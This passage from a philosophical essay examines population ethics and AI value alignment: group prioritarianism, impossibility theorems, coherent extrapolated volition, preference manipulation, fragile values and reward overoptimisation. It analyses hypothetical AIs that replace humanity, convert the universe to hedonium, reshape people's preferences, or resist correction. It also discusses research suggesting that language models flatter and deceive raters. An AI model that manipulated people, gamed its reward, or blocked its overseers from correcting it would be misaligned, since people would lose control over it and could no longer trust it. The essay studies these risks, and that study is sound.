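This total is positive, so the priority for humans applies and creating the human is an improvement. If the distant animals do not exist, the total is −49 and creating the human is wrong. So whether it is right to have a child could depend on whether distant animals exist, even if nobody here will ever meet them.

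The writer answered that it would be wrong to inflict huge harms on animals to create a moderately well-off human. This answer covers a version of the case where existing animals lose 50 units, but not one where the suffering animals come into existence along with the human.

A preference for humane values also does not protect the people alive now. Another commenter imagined an AI that decides fixing humanity would take too much time and too many resources, so it kills everyone and repopulates the planet with genetically similar humans who lack the old cultural biases. The writer thought this would be bad, but far better than replacing humans with paperclip maximisers. A separate duty to existing people rules out the AI's plan. The writer compared the case to killing disabled people and creating able-bodied ones, which is wrong in itself and not just because of its side effects.

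### A share for every group

Hong tries to show that replacing humanity would be worse, while still assuming that only well-being matters. His proposal, group prioritarianism, appeals to fairness between groups. For example, suppose a nature reserve would let the last 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being each per year, and a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people one extra unit each. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve 500, but many people would save the bears. Hong explains this preference by arguing that benefits matter more when they go to a group with less well-being, though others would say that biodiversity is valuable in itself.

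If W_h is the total well-being of humans and W_s that of super-beneficiaries, the value of a population is

O = g(W_h) + g(W_s)

where g rises ever more slowly as well-being increases, as a square root does. Ordinary prioritarianism applies such a function to each individual, whereas Hong applies it to each group's total.

In his main example, super-beneficiaries produce 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, humans get x of them, and each unit gives humans one unit of well-being. With square roots, the value is

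O = √x + √(1000 × (100 − x))

This is highest when x is 100/1001, so humans should get about 0.1% of the resources. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans should get 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If g is a logarithm instead, each group should get half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

With square roots, the best division has a value of about 316.39, and giving everything to super-beneficiaries has a value of about 316.23. Replacing humanity therefore loses only 0.05% of the value. An agent that found it slightly inconvenient to keep humans could have enough reason to get rid of them.

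The result also depends on what counts as a group. If all minds belong to one group, Hong's view becomes total utilitarianism, and if each mind is its own group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Both views favour replacement. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help explain large differences in well-being, such as humans and super-beneficiaries. He leaves a full theory of groups to others.

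Another problem is that creating new groups can raise the sum of square roots even when total well-being falls. Suppose a society has a total well-being of 1,000, whose square root is 31.6. If the majority starts to oppress bald people slightly, there may be two groups, with totals of 500 and 499. Their square roots add up to 44.7, so the oppression would count as an improvement. To avoid this, Hong holds that populations containing different groups are not comparable. This implies that we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but also that dividing a society by oppression does not make it worse, and that a world of humans alone is neither better nor worse than one they share with super-beneficiaries.

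Hong accepts another odd result, that whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to someone else could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He sees this as an advantage when a group has suffered past injustice. He is more worried that doubling the well-being of an enormous, barely contented population could be less good than adding one person with an acceptable life to a small royal family. This happens only if the function flattens out faster than a square root or a logarithm, so Hong could avoid it by using one of those.

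His view protects humans as a group but not the things they value. If well-being is pleasure, a colony of humans on a pleasure drug would be at least as good as a colony of artists, and better if the drugged humans got more pleasure from humanity's share.

### What impossibility theorems prove

Each of these repairs has unwelcome implications, and several theorems in population ethics give reason to expect that. They show that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of certain conditions that most people find plausible. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, by the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, describes a simple theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It has four conditions, which all apply when other things are equal.

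- **Quality:** some population of equally well-off people with very high well-being is at least as good as any population with very low positive well-being.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** if a well-off group lives alongside a large enough badly-off group, it would be at least as good if everyone were equal, at a level only slightly above that of the badly off.
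- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

To see the conflict, consider four populations. The million people in the second stand for however many the inequality condition requires.

| Population | People and well-being |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 |
| Q | The same 1,000 at 101, and 1,000,000 others at 1 |
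| R | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| S | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

Suppose P is a population of the kind the quality condition describes, so P is at least as good as S. Dominance addition implies that Q is no worse than P. Inequality aversion implies that R is at least as good as Q, and egalitarian dominance implies that S is better than R. If we can rank every pair of populations consistently, S must be better than P, which contradicts the claim that P is at least as good as S.

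A consistent ranking is still possible under the theorem. Total utilitarianism provides one, but it rejects the quality condition, because S has a total of 3,003,000 and P only 100,000. A perfectionist rejects inequality aversion when greater equality would destroy the best things in life. Someone who cares what kinds of minds exist can reject dominance addition when the added minds are paperclip maximisers, but this does not avoid the problem, because everyone in the four populations could be human. Hong's view has the same difficulty within each group, and he accepts that any way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion has some other unattractive feature.

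Critics of a repair therefore have to argue that its implausible implication is worse than those of the alternatives. Some philosophers conclude that a good theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, a position O'Brien attributes to Zuber and colleagues (2021). He adds that the literature has paid little attention to animals. This may matter, since someone who would accept S as a population of humans might not accept it as a population of mice.

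### An agent without an exact objective

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Any such ranking violates some strong moral intuition, and people do not agree on which one to give up, so he thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to choose. Combining total and average well-being does not help, because a weighting that seems reasonable for today's population may make the average almost irrelevant once the population is much larger. Learning the objective from people does not help either if it still ranks every pair of outcomes.

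He suggests leaving some comparisons open instead. In the example, the agent must leave at least two of the four open. If it left open only whether P is at least as good as S, the other three comparisons would still imply that S is better.

Alternatively, the agent could give each comparison a probability. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of k comparisons, at least one must be 1/k or more.

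Uncertainty protects humans only if the agent acts cautiously on it. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a universe of simple minds would be better than one of humans, and 30% sure of the opposite. Under one rule that Eckersley suggests, the agent takes the option most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise asks for supervision. The lead here is 40 percentage points, so an agent that requires 50 will ask, but one that requires 30 will replace humans. Another of his rules has the agent choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best, in proportion to their probabilities. If both options qualify, the agent has a 70% chance of replacing humans.

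Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, whereas uncertain agents will not unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second claim is doubtful, because an uncertain agent might still want to control resources that would be useful whatever turned out to be best.

### Values or species

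The two-question test might merely favour humans. One commenter on *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* compared the test's priorities to those of a ruler who mainly wants more happy nobles. The ruler also wants the peasants to be happy, but only if the nobles lose nothing, and worries about unhappy peasants mostly because they might cause trouble. The commenter was uncomfortable to recognise the same attitude in their own behaviour.

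The writer replied that the ruler mistreats peasants who exist, whereas deciding not to create someone disrespects nobody. This is a good answer to the charge of mistreatment, but it does not explain why we should create minds with humane values rather than others.

Another commenter explained that we are human and want more of ourselves, and that there is no objective reason beyond that. The writer denied that species was what mattered, and would rather create an AI with human-like values than a human sociopath, even leaving aside any harm the sociopath might do. The test therefore does not favour humans as a species. But as the commenter noted, it is still based on human values, and a paperclip maximiser could use a similar test to favour minds that love paperclips.

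The writer could answer, as Moore would, that love and knowledge are good no matter who values them. Or the writer could admit that the test expresses what humans care about and deny that this is a fault. The second answer is reasonable for someone who thinks value depends on human nature, but it gives a hedonist no reason to change their mind.

It is also unclear which human values a mind would need. The writer cited Yudkowsky's suggestion that consciousness, sympathy and boredom are essential. The commenter asked why a solitary being should need sympathy, and suggested that a mind without boredom could enjoy its one favourite thing and then die happy. A population of such specialists, each with a different interest, might be more varied than a population of similar, well-rounded minds. The writer conceded that other kinds of mind might be worth creating for variety once enough minds with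 humane values existed.

Even if the test favours the right minds, it applies only to minds that do not exist yet. According to *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, there are about 20 quadrillion ants, and if each had the same moral worth as a human, their combined utility would be a few million times humanity's. The test gives no reason to breed ants, but the writer gives existing animals roughly the same moral significance as existing humans. Humans would then owe ants most of what they have, unless ants feel too little to count. The writer thinks happiness requires a fairly complex brain, which may exclude ants but probably not mice.

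The same problem would arise if someone made simple minds by mistake. In the earlier post, the writer considered creatures that want only giant cheesecakes, and tentatively suggested that humans might have to let them make some cheesecakes but should limit their reproduction to save resources for minds with humane values.

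## The view that an AI should learn values instead of being given a formula

Anyone who wants a machine to favour minds with humane values has to say which values those are, and will probably leave some out. Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that nobody should write such a list for a powerful AI. He complained that most people who proposed a morality for machines offered a few great principles and no plan for what to do if the principles were wrong. If human psychology had 245 drives and programmers copied only ten, the machine would disregard the other 235, for instance by keeping people safe at the cost of their freedom.

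He proposed that the machine should study people to find out what they want. This seems to avoid the replacement argument, because that argument concerns an agent that already aims to maximise total satisfaction. A machine that studied people would soon discover that most of them want to go on living.

### Watching what people choose

The most direct way to study what people want is to look at their choices. Developers of language models, for example, show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then give each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the choices. A common formula is

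chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where exp is the exponential function. The formula works for other choices too. If a woman picks tea over coffee nine times out of ten, tea's score is 2.2 higher than coffee's. The machine then looks for actions with high scores.

One difficulty is that people choose badly when they lack information. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that learned only from his request would conclude that he wanted the empty box.

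The scores also reflect how consistently someone chooses, which may differ from how much they care. If a digital mind picks a red button over a green one 999 times out of 1,000, the gap between its scores is 6.9, three times the tea drinker's, though she may love tea and choose less consistently because she is easily distracted. If a machine added up such scores across minds, a designer could raise the total by building minds that choose more consistently.

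Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain about what they are. Such a machine has a reason to let people correct it. Suppose it assigns its plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it asks first, people will stop it in the bad case, so the expected value is 7. The benefit of asking would be smaller if the machine expected people to answer wrongly, and there would be none if it were certain of its plan.

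Russell's proposal makes a machine easier to correct, but it does not settle whose preferences the machine should satisfy. If programmers told it to satisfy as many preferences as possible, whoever had them, it could create a billion minds that want there to be at least fourteen stars. It could do this even if it were very unsure what humans want, because it would have no doubt about what the new minds wanted.

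### Extrapolating people's wishes

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on people's *volition*, which is what they would want under better conditions. If Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B. For harder questions, the AI would predict what living humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

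1. **They knew more.** Fred would know where the diamond was.
2. **They thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition does not include the killing.
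4. **They had grown up farther together.** People change their minds through contact with others, so the AI should not predict what each would think alone in a padded cell.

The AI would also ignore any desire that a person would not want it to consider. If the predictions became too uncertain or contradictory, it would stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing.

The next step is to combine billions of volitions. The AI would act only where they *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, because a strong wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

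The AI would act where people's extrapolated volitions cohere and leave people alone elsewhere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree that they did not want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. If people's volitions did not cohere on anything, the programmers would probably have defined extrapolation badly and should reconsider the definition. But Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions until one seems to work, because that one would probably just be the first whose flaws the programmers couldn't see.

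Part of the appeal of having an AI learn values is that people who disagree about values could still agree on the procedure, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle it by experiment. The analogy is imperfect because the electron has only one mass, while two people might still want different things after unlimited reflection.

### Telling the AI to do what is right

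In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to work out what is morally right and do it. The AI would again learn its values, but from moral truth, if there is any, rather than from what people want. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes Bostrom's account of what would follow if hedonistic total utilitarianism were true. The AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, and everyone would probably die, even though nobody had programmed the AI with that formula.

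Bostrom's less demanding alternative is to have the AI do whatever humanity's extrapolated volition prefers, as long as it is morally permissible. This could save humanity if people may use some resources for themselves. But total utilitarianism, as philosophers usually state it, permits only the best act, so if it is true, this AI would also make hedonium unless several acts tied for best.

Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and turn the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium. He thinks someone could choose this and still give morality great weight, since nearly all the possible good would exist anyway. Häggström objects that the hedonium elsewhere is the same whichever option one chooses, so it cannot excuse what happens in the Milky Way, which might contain 10²⁴ thriving beings when it could have contained 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström compares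 Bostrom's reasoning to defending a murder by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference, but doubts that anyone can reconcile it with taking this morality seriously.

Häggström seems right if the sum of pleasure is all that matters. In *Superintelligence 24* (2015), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant defended the preserve by suggesting that the universe might be infinite, so a finite loss would make no moral difference. Another pointed out that no finite action would then matter. The first participant also thought people would be more likely to build the AI well if they could keep part of the galaxy. This is a better reply because a utilitarian can accept it. Giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than one part in a hundred billion. But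 the programmers would have to build the promise of a preserve into the AI's goal, because a pure maximiser would have no reason to keep that promise afterwards.

### Whose wishes count

Coherent extrapolated volition protects humans mainly because it starts from the wishes of all living humans and only them. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other animals. First, if people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated volitions will presumably do so, whereas counting animals directly could make a mistake permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might have alarming wishes, such as to become god-emperors and rule over other animals that suffer. Third, living humans might support or obstruct the project, so including all of them is an obvious basis for agreement. A minority who cared strongly about animals could use their share of influence to protect them.

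Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify counting only the people who build the AI. The case for counting all humans therefore depends heavily on the third, which concerns avoiding conflict rather than whose interests matter. People could also dispute whether equal weighting is a good basis for agreement. One commenter imagined a rich woman proposing to weight people by their present influence, and a mother of many children proposing to include future generations. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they seem a poor way to secure those people's cooperation.

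*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings, including any future digital minds. Moret compares extrapolating only humans' volitions to extrapolating only men's, or only those of the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI. On reflection, the men might decide to treat women's interests as equal to their own, but nobody would think it fair to make women depend on that. Moret thinks animals have even more to fear, because humans already cause them immense suffering on farms for the sake of taste. An AI that served only humans might also spread wild animals to other planets or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. He considers these strong reasons to include non-humans, though other considerations could still outweigh them.

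Russell has suggested that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that it would be hard to justify building a machine that cared about animals more than people do. This reassures only those who expect extrapolated humans to be kind. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of them would happily allow people to own artificial minds as slaves. It proposes a check in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors can accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others if given unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

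Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that powerful beings beyond Earth may have norms of their own. He thinks it might be objectionable and unwise to build a superintelligence that promotes only the welfare of humans and other life on Earth.

### A hundred humans and a thousand copies

Including digital minds among those whose wishes count creates a problem that including women or mice does not, because someone can copy digital minds to gain influence. Suppose 100 people live on an island, and an AI will use the island's power supply according to the extrapolated wishes of everyone who counts. One islander, Petra, makes 1,000 copies of a digital mind that wants all the power to be used to make more copies. Petra agrees with the copies, but the other 99 people want to keep the power for humans.

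| Rule | For the copies | For the humans | How Petra could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every mind | 1,001 | 99 | She has no need to |
| One vote for every human | 1 | 99 | Persuade the others to count her copies as human |
| Copies share their maker's vote | 1 | 99 | Hide who made them |
| Identical minds share a vote | 2 | 99 | Make each copy slightly different |
| Only minds that existed by an agreed date | 1 | 99 | Make the copies before that date |

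Under the first rule, 99 copies would have been enough. Counting the strength of wishes helps the humans only if they care far more than the copies do. If each of the 99 has a wish of strength 10, and Petra and the copies each have a wish of strength 1, Petra's side still wins by 1,001 to 990. Petra could also design copies with stronger wishes.

Shulman and Bostrom favour arrangements like the one in which copies share their maker's vote, which removes the reason to create minds for their votes. But 1,000 copies would then have almost no say, even if they were in agony. Programmers could design the AI to protect the copies from suffering without giving each one a vote, but they would then have to decide which interests deserve protection and which deserve a vote. They would be writing part of the AI's morality by hand instead of having the AI learn it.

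Bargaining instead of voting can make matters worse. In one model of bargaining, everyone negotiates knowing that if talks fail, a lottery will make one participant dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Say that a good future is worth 1 to each human, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. If the lottery includes 100 humans who would each create a good future and n minds that would create hell, its value to a human is

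(100 − 100n) / (100 + n)

With one such mind the lottery is worth nothing, and with two it is worth about −0.98. With two, the humans would be better off giving up the entire future in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agreed that this was enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

Even without Petra, an AI that tries to fulfil as many wishes as possible, no matter whose they are, has a reason to create easily satisfied minds itself. Counting only the wishes of humans alive today removes that reason, but the AI could still change those humans so that their wishes are easier to fulfil.

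### Making people easier to satisfy

A machine that learns what people want can also affect what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. The usual model of such problems has a fixed function that gives each action a reward, but in this one the reward depends on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

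They describe a man called Bob who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100, because Bob still dislikes it, and each later one scores 100. If we score doing nothing as 0, the total from showing him conspiracy theories H times is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

An AI that adds up the satisfaction Bob feels at each moment will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead.

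Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the AI can change a person's preferences once, irreversibly. A system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the average reward it can achieve afterwards is higher than the best average it could achieve without the change. The reward lost by influencing someone is limited, while the gain continues indefinitely. If the change loses 1,000 units of satisfaction at first and then gains one a day, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 days. Making a person's preferences easier to satisfy is a change of this kind. Like Arneson's pill, it replaces what someone cares about without killing them.

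Making the AI short-sighted does not reliably prevent this. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets attention now, even though it makes people distrust later recommendations. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning.

The AI could judge its actions by something other than how satisfied the person is at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities and find a fault in each.

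| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI makes them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds them to wishes they have outgrown |
| The judgement they would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI cannot help them to develop better preferences, and may still change them for the worse |
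| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not affect how their preferences develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| One privileged judgement, such as that of an idealised self | Someone has to choose it, and acting on it may turn the person against it |
| Every judgement the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

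A counterexample adapted from Parfit applies to the third row, which may look safest. Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. If the AI is judged by his original ambition, it should keep him writing poetry for the rest of his life.

Coherent extrapolated volition belongs in the seventh row. The last row would protect people best against becoming easily satisfied, because their present selves would judge the change to be worse, even if their altered selves were grateful for it. Bob's AI would have to leave him alone. It would also have to leave alone a person whose preferences were harming them, if they might later object to having changed.

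These examples are invented, and the theorem describes what an ideal planner would do, not how often real systems do it. But developers train language models on people's ratings of finished answers, so a model can earn a high rating by persuading or flattering the rater as well as by giving a good answer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models flatter and sometimes deceive. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should count.

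### If idealised humans chose replacement

Suppose an AI correctly extrapolates human values and finds that people who knew more and thought longer would agree with Tännsjö and let happier minds replace them. The procedure would then lead to the replacement that many of its supporters hoped it would prevent.

Yudkowsky's general view suggests that our horror would not prove the result wrong. Most Americans in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and he thinks even a very good future is bound to horrify people today in some way. Someone who trusts the procedure for this reason has to be willing to accept replacement if that is the result.

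Yudkowsky also proposed rules that gave some protection against surprising conclusions. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Our distant selves could therefore forbid something more easily than they could command it, and replacing humanity would need an exceptionally strong and predictable agreement. A minority with a strong wish to live might be enough to prevent it. But Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules while writing the essay. He worried that applying them from the start could make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct, so he no longer wanted to include them unless they could avoid that problem.

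Another safeguard is a *Last Judge*, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the AI. The judge could refuse to let humanity die out, but could also block moral progress. Arbital gives the example that if the ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle.

The extrapolation itself might be flawed. One philosophical objection to trusting idealised selves is that a perfected version of you might find your actual life so inferior that it would recommend death. A commenter on Arbital suggested giving the idealised self only knowledge and skills you could acquire with enough time. It would then regard you as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how your life could improve. This helps if idealised humans would choose replacement out of contempt for ordinary lives, but not if they would choose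 it because they had accepted total utilitarianism.

One could also extrapolate each person's values separately and let everyone decide for themselves, so that nobody would be replaced because others thought it best. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because he thought a collective decision could never undo it, whereas a collective procedure can later decide to give individuals control of their own lives. He admitted that if libertarians were right about individual rights, he would be wrong to design a procedure that allowed the majority to coerce anyone.

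## How much is lost when an aim is slightly wrong

An AI's aim will probably contain mistakes, whether programmers write it by hand or the AI learns it from people. Yudkowsky thinks even small mistakes can lose nearly all the possible value, so a rough description of human values might not be good enough. He imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long, and an AI that has only 950 of those bytes. He thinks this AI could achieve none of the possible value, rather than 95% of it, because the missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious of all this happiness.

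Fragility is a separate claim from complexity, so human values could be complex without being fragile. A telephone directory is complex because it is a long list that no formula generates, but if 50 of its 1,000 numbers are wrong, the other 950 still work. A password is much shorter, yet it fails if a single character is wrong.

### When small errors stay small

Some errors in an aim are provably harmless. Let V(x) be the true value of an outcome x, and let W(x) be the score that the AI's specification gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than e. The AI chooses the outcome a with the highest score, although another outcome, b, is really the best. Since W(a) is at least as high as W(b),

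V(a) ≥ W(a) − e ≥ W(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

If outcomes are scored from 0 to 100 and a specification's scores are never wrong by more than 5 points, an AI that maximises those scores will choose an outcome at most 10 points worse than the best one available, however powerful the AI is.

Value is fragile only if a small change in the specification can cause a large error in the value assigned to some outcome the AI could bring about. If the specification leaves out consciousness, for example, a universe of unconscious machines that make discoveries and keep each other company might score 100 but be worth 0. Nobody would notice the error beforehand, because everyone who has ever made a friend or a discovery was conscious, so the specification would be right about every case people had checked.

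### Losing boredom, or losing consciousness

Yudkowsky gives his main examples in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. One is a mind with almost all human values but no boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third has every human value except concern for conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether the third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

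He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would. He would welcome a civilisation full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks it would arise only if whatever shaped the future had inherited human values in detail, including the liking for variety.

One objection is that any capable mind would need something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck with poor methods. Yudkowsky answers that most maximisers would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they found. For instance, an agent that mines gold has to look for better ways of mining, but it has no reason to tire of gold.

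The examples persuade only people who share the values in question. A hedonist would see little wrong with repeating the best possible experience forever, and would consider only the third future worthless. The examples also involve things that much else depends on. Without consciousness, nobody could enjoy beauty or friendship. But if the AI's aim left out people's desire for a good reputation, they would miss having one, while most of what they care about could survive.

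### What happens to goods that the aim omits

A mathematical result supports part of Yudkowsky's claim. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose aim includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but the features compete for limited resources. The machine maximises its own score.

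Suppose pleasure and freedom are the only two goods, and there are 16 units of resources to divide between them. With x units spent on pleasure and y on freedom, the person's value is

V = log₂ x + log₂ y

so doubling the resources for either good adds one point. The machine's aim mentions only pleasure, and its score is log₂ x.

| Spent on pleasure | Spent on freedom | Machine's score | Person's value |
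|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.00 | 4.81 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 15.99 | 0.01 | 4.00 | −2.64 |

At first the machine helps, because the person had too little pleasure. Once it has put eight units into pleasure, the loss of freedom outweighs each further gain. The step from the third row to the fourth raises the machine's score by less than a tenth of a point but lowers the person's value by more than six. The machine takes the last units from freedom only because they still add a little pleasure.

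Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every good omitted from its score must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could raise its score by taking more from that good. They point out that this alone need not be a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. If the machine always had to leave 4 units for freedom, it would end with 12 units for pleasure and a value of 5.58, up from 4.81 at the start.

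The paper's main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds, pursuing any incomplete aim eventually brings the person's value down to any given level, as long as an omitted good can fall far enough. The theorem also works in reverse, so without the condition there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns and rising costs are two common reasons for the condition to hold.

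A website that recommends content illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. If they tell the system to maximise any two of the four, the overall value to them may rise at first but eventually falls below where it started. This result was calculated from an invented formula rather than measured on a real website.

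### Goods that do not compete

The theorem assumes that all goods share a resource constraint that tightens whenever any good increases, so more of one always leaves less for the others. This assumption fails if, for example, pleasure depends only on electricity and freedom only on land, and neither resource can replace the other. The machine can then use all the electricity without taking any land, and freedom may survive even though the aim doesn't include it.

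Some human goods hardly compete with one another. For example, telling a friend the truth takes about as much energy as lying. But a premise of the replacement argument is that minds compete for resources, and an agent with good technology could turn most resources into whatever it wants. Humans would escape replacement only if they needed something the agent could not use.

The theorem also concerns goods that the aim leaves out, not goods that it weights slightly wrongly. In the example, suppose the machine's aim includes both goods but gives pleasure a weight of 1.1 and freedom a weight of 0.9. It spends 8.8 units on pleasure and 7.2 on freedom, and the person's value is 5.99 instead of 6. The person loses almost nothing from these wrong weights but would lose everything if the aim omitted one of the goods, so it matters what kinds of mistake a real AI's aim would contain.

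Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every omitted good unchanged, so that any increase in its score is a real improvement. This is difficult because people who forgot to mention a good may also forget to tell the machine to leave it alone. The second is for people to keep changing the aim. With 2 units spent on pleasure and 14 on freedom, they would tell the machine to increase pleasure, then stop it when the two were equal.

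In the worst case, changing the aim does not help either, because a machine could destroy an enormous amount of freedom for a tiny gain in pleasure before anyone reacted. The safest policy is then to switch it off immediately. People can guarantee some improvement if the machine never wastes resources, they can react faster than it changes the world, and it does not stop them from correcting it. To do so, they must always have it pursue the goods that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but a satisfaction maximiser that had already taken control would allow neither.

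### Faces without noses

Developers rarely write an AI's aim one feature at a time, and a learned aim may go wrong in ways other than omitting a feature. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares human values with human faces. Faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical, yet a machine that learns to produce faces from photographs doesn't usually leave out the nose. It learns the whole pattern, including many details that nobody could have listed. If AI systems learned values in the same way, they would be unlikely to get everything right except consciousness.

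The comparison is a good reply to Yudkowsky's examples, since each removes one whole value and leaves the rest intact. Whether it answers his general claim depends on what the AI does with the pattern it has learned. A program that generates typical faces stays close to the photographs it was trained on, but a program that searches all possible images for the one a face detector scores highest may find something that hardly resembles a face, because the detector wasn't trained on such images. Similarly, an AI that acts as good people typically act needs only a roughly accurate idea of goodness, while an AI that searches for the best possible universe needs a standard that stays accurate in very unfamiliar cases.

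People are also much better at recognising faces than at recognising good futures. If some futures look wonderful but are awful, people will label them wrongly, and a machine that learns perfectly from those labels will repeat the mistake.

How fragile value is depends on what kind of error the aim contains and what the AI does with that aim. Two people who agree completely about what humans value may still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one expects a single machine to maximise a fixed formula forever and the other expects many systems of limited power that people can keep correcting. The size of an error is also hard to define. Two goals that sound almost the same to a person might be far apart in the terms a machine uses to represent the world, and two that are close in those terms might differ in a way that matters.

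Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured an effect of this kind in 2022. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers for the imitation scores and checked what the original judge thought of them. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation score kept rising. For one method, which samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a simple formula fitted the results:

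true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.05, the true score peaks at 5 when d is 10 and falls back to zero when d is 20. Larger imitation models generally did better.

This experiment supports the claim that a learned standard can fail under strong optimisation. It also shows that moderate optimisation improves the answers, and that better learning allows more optimisation. The experiment is old and its judge was a model, so it is weak evidence of how much value people would lose if a far more capable system made the same kind of mistake about the future of the world.

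### Knowing values and pursuing them

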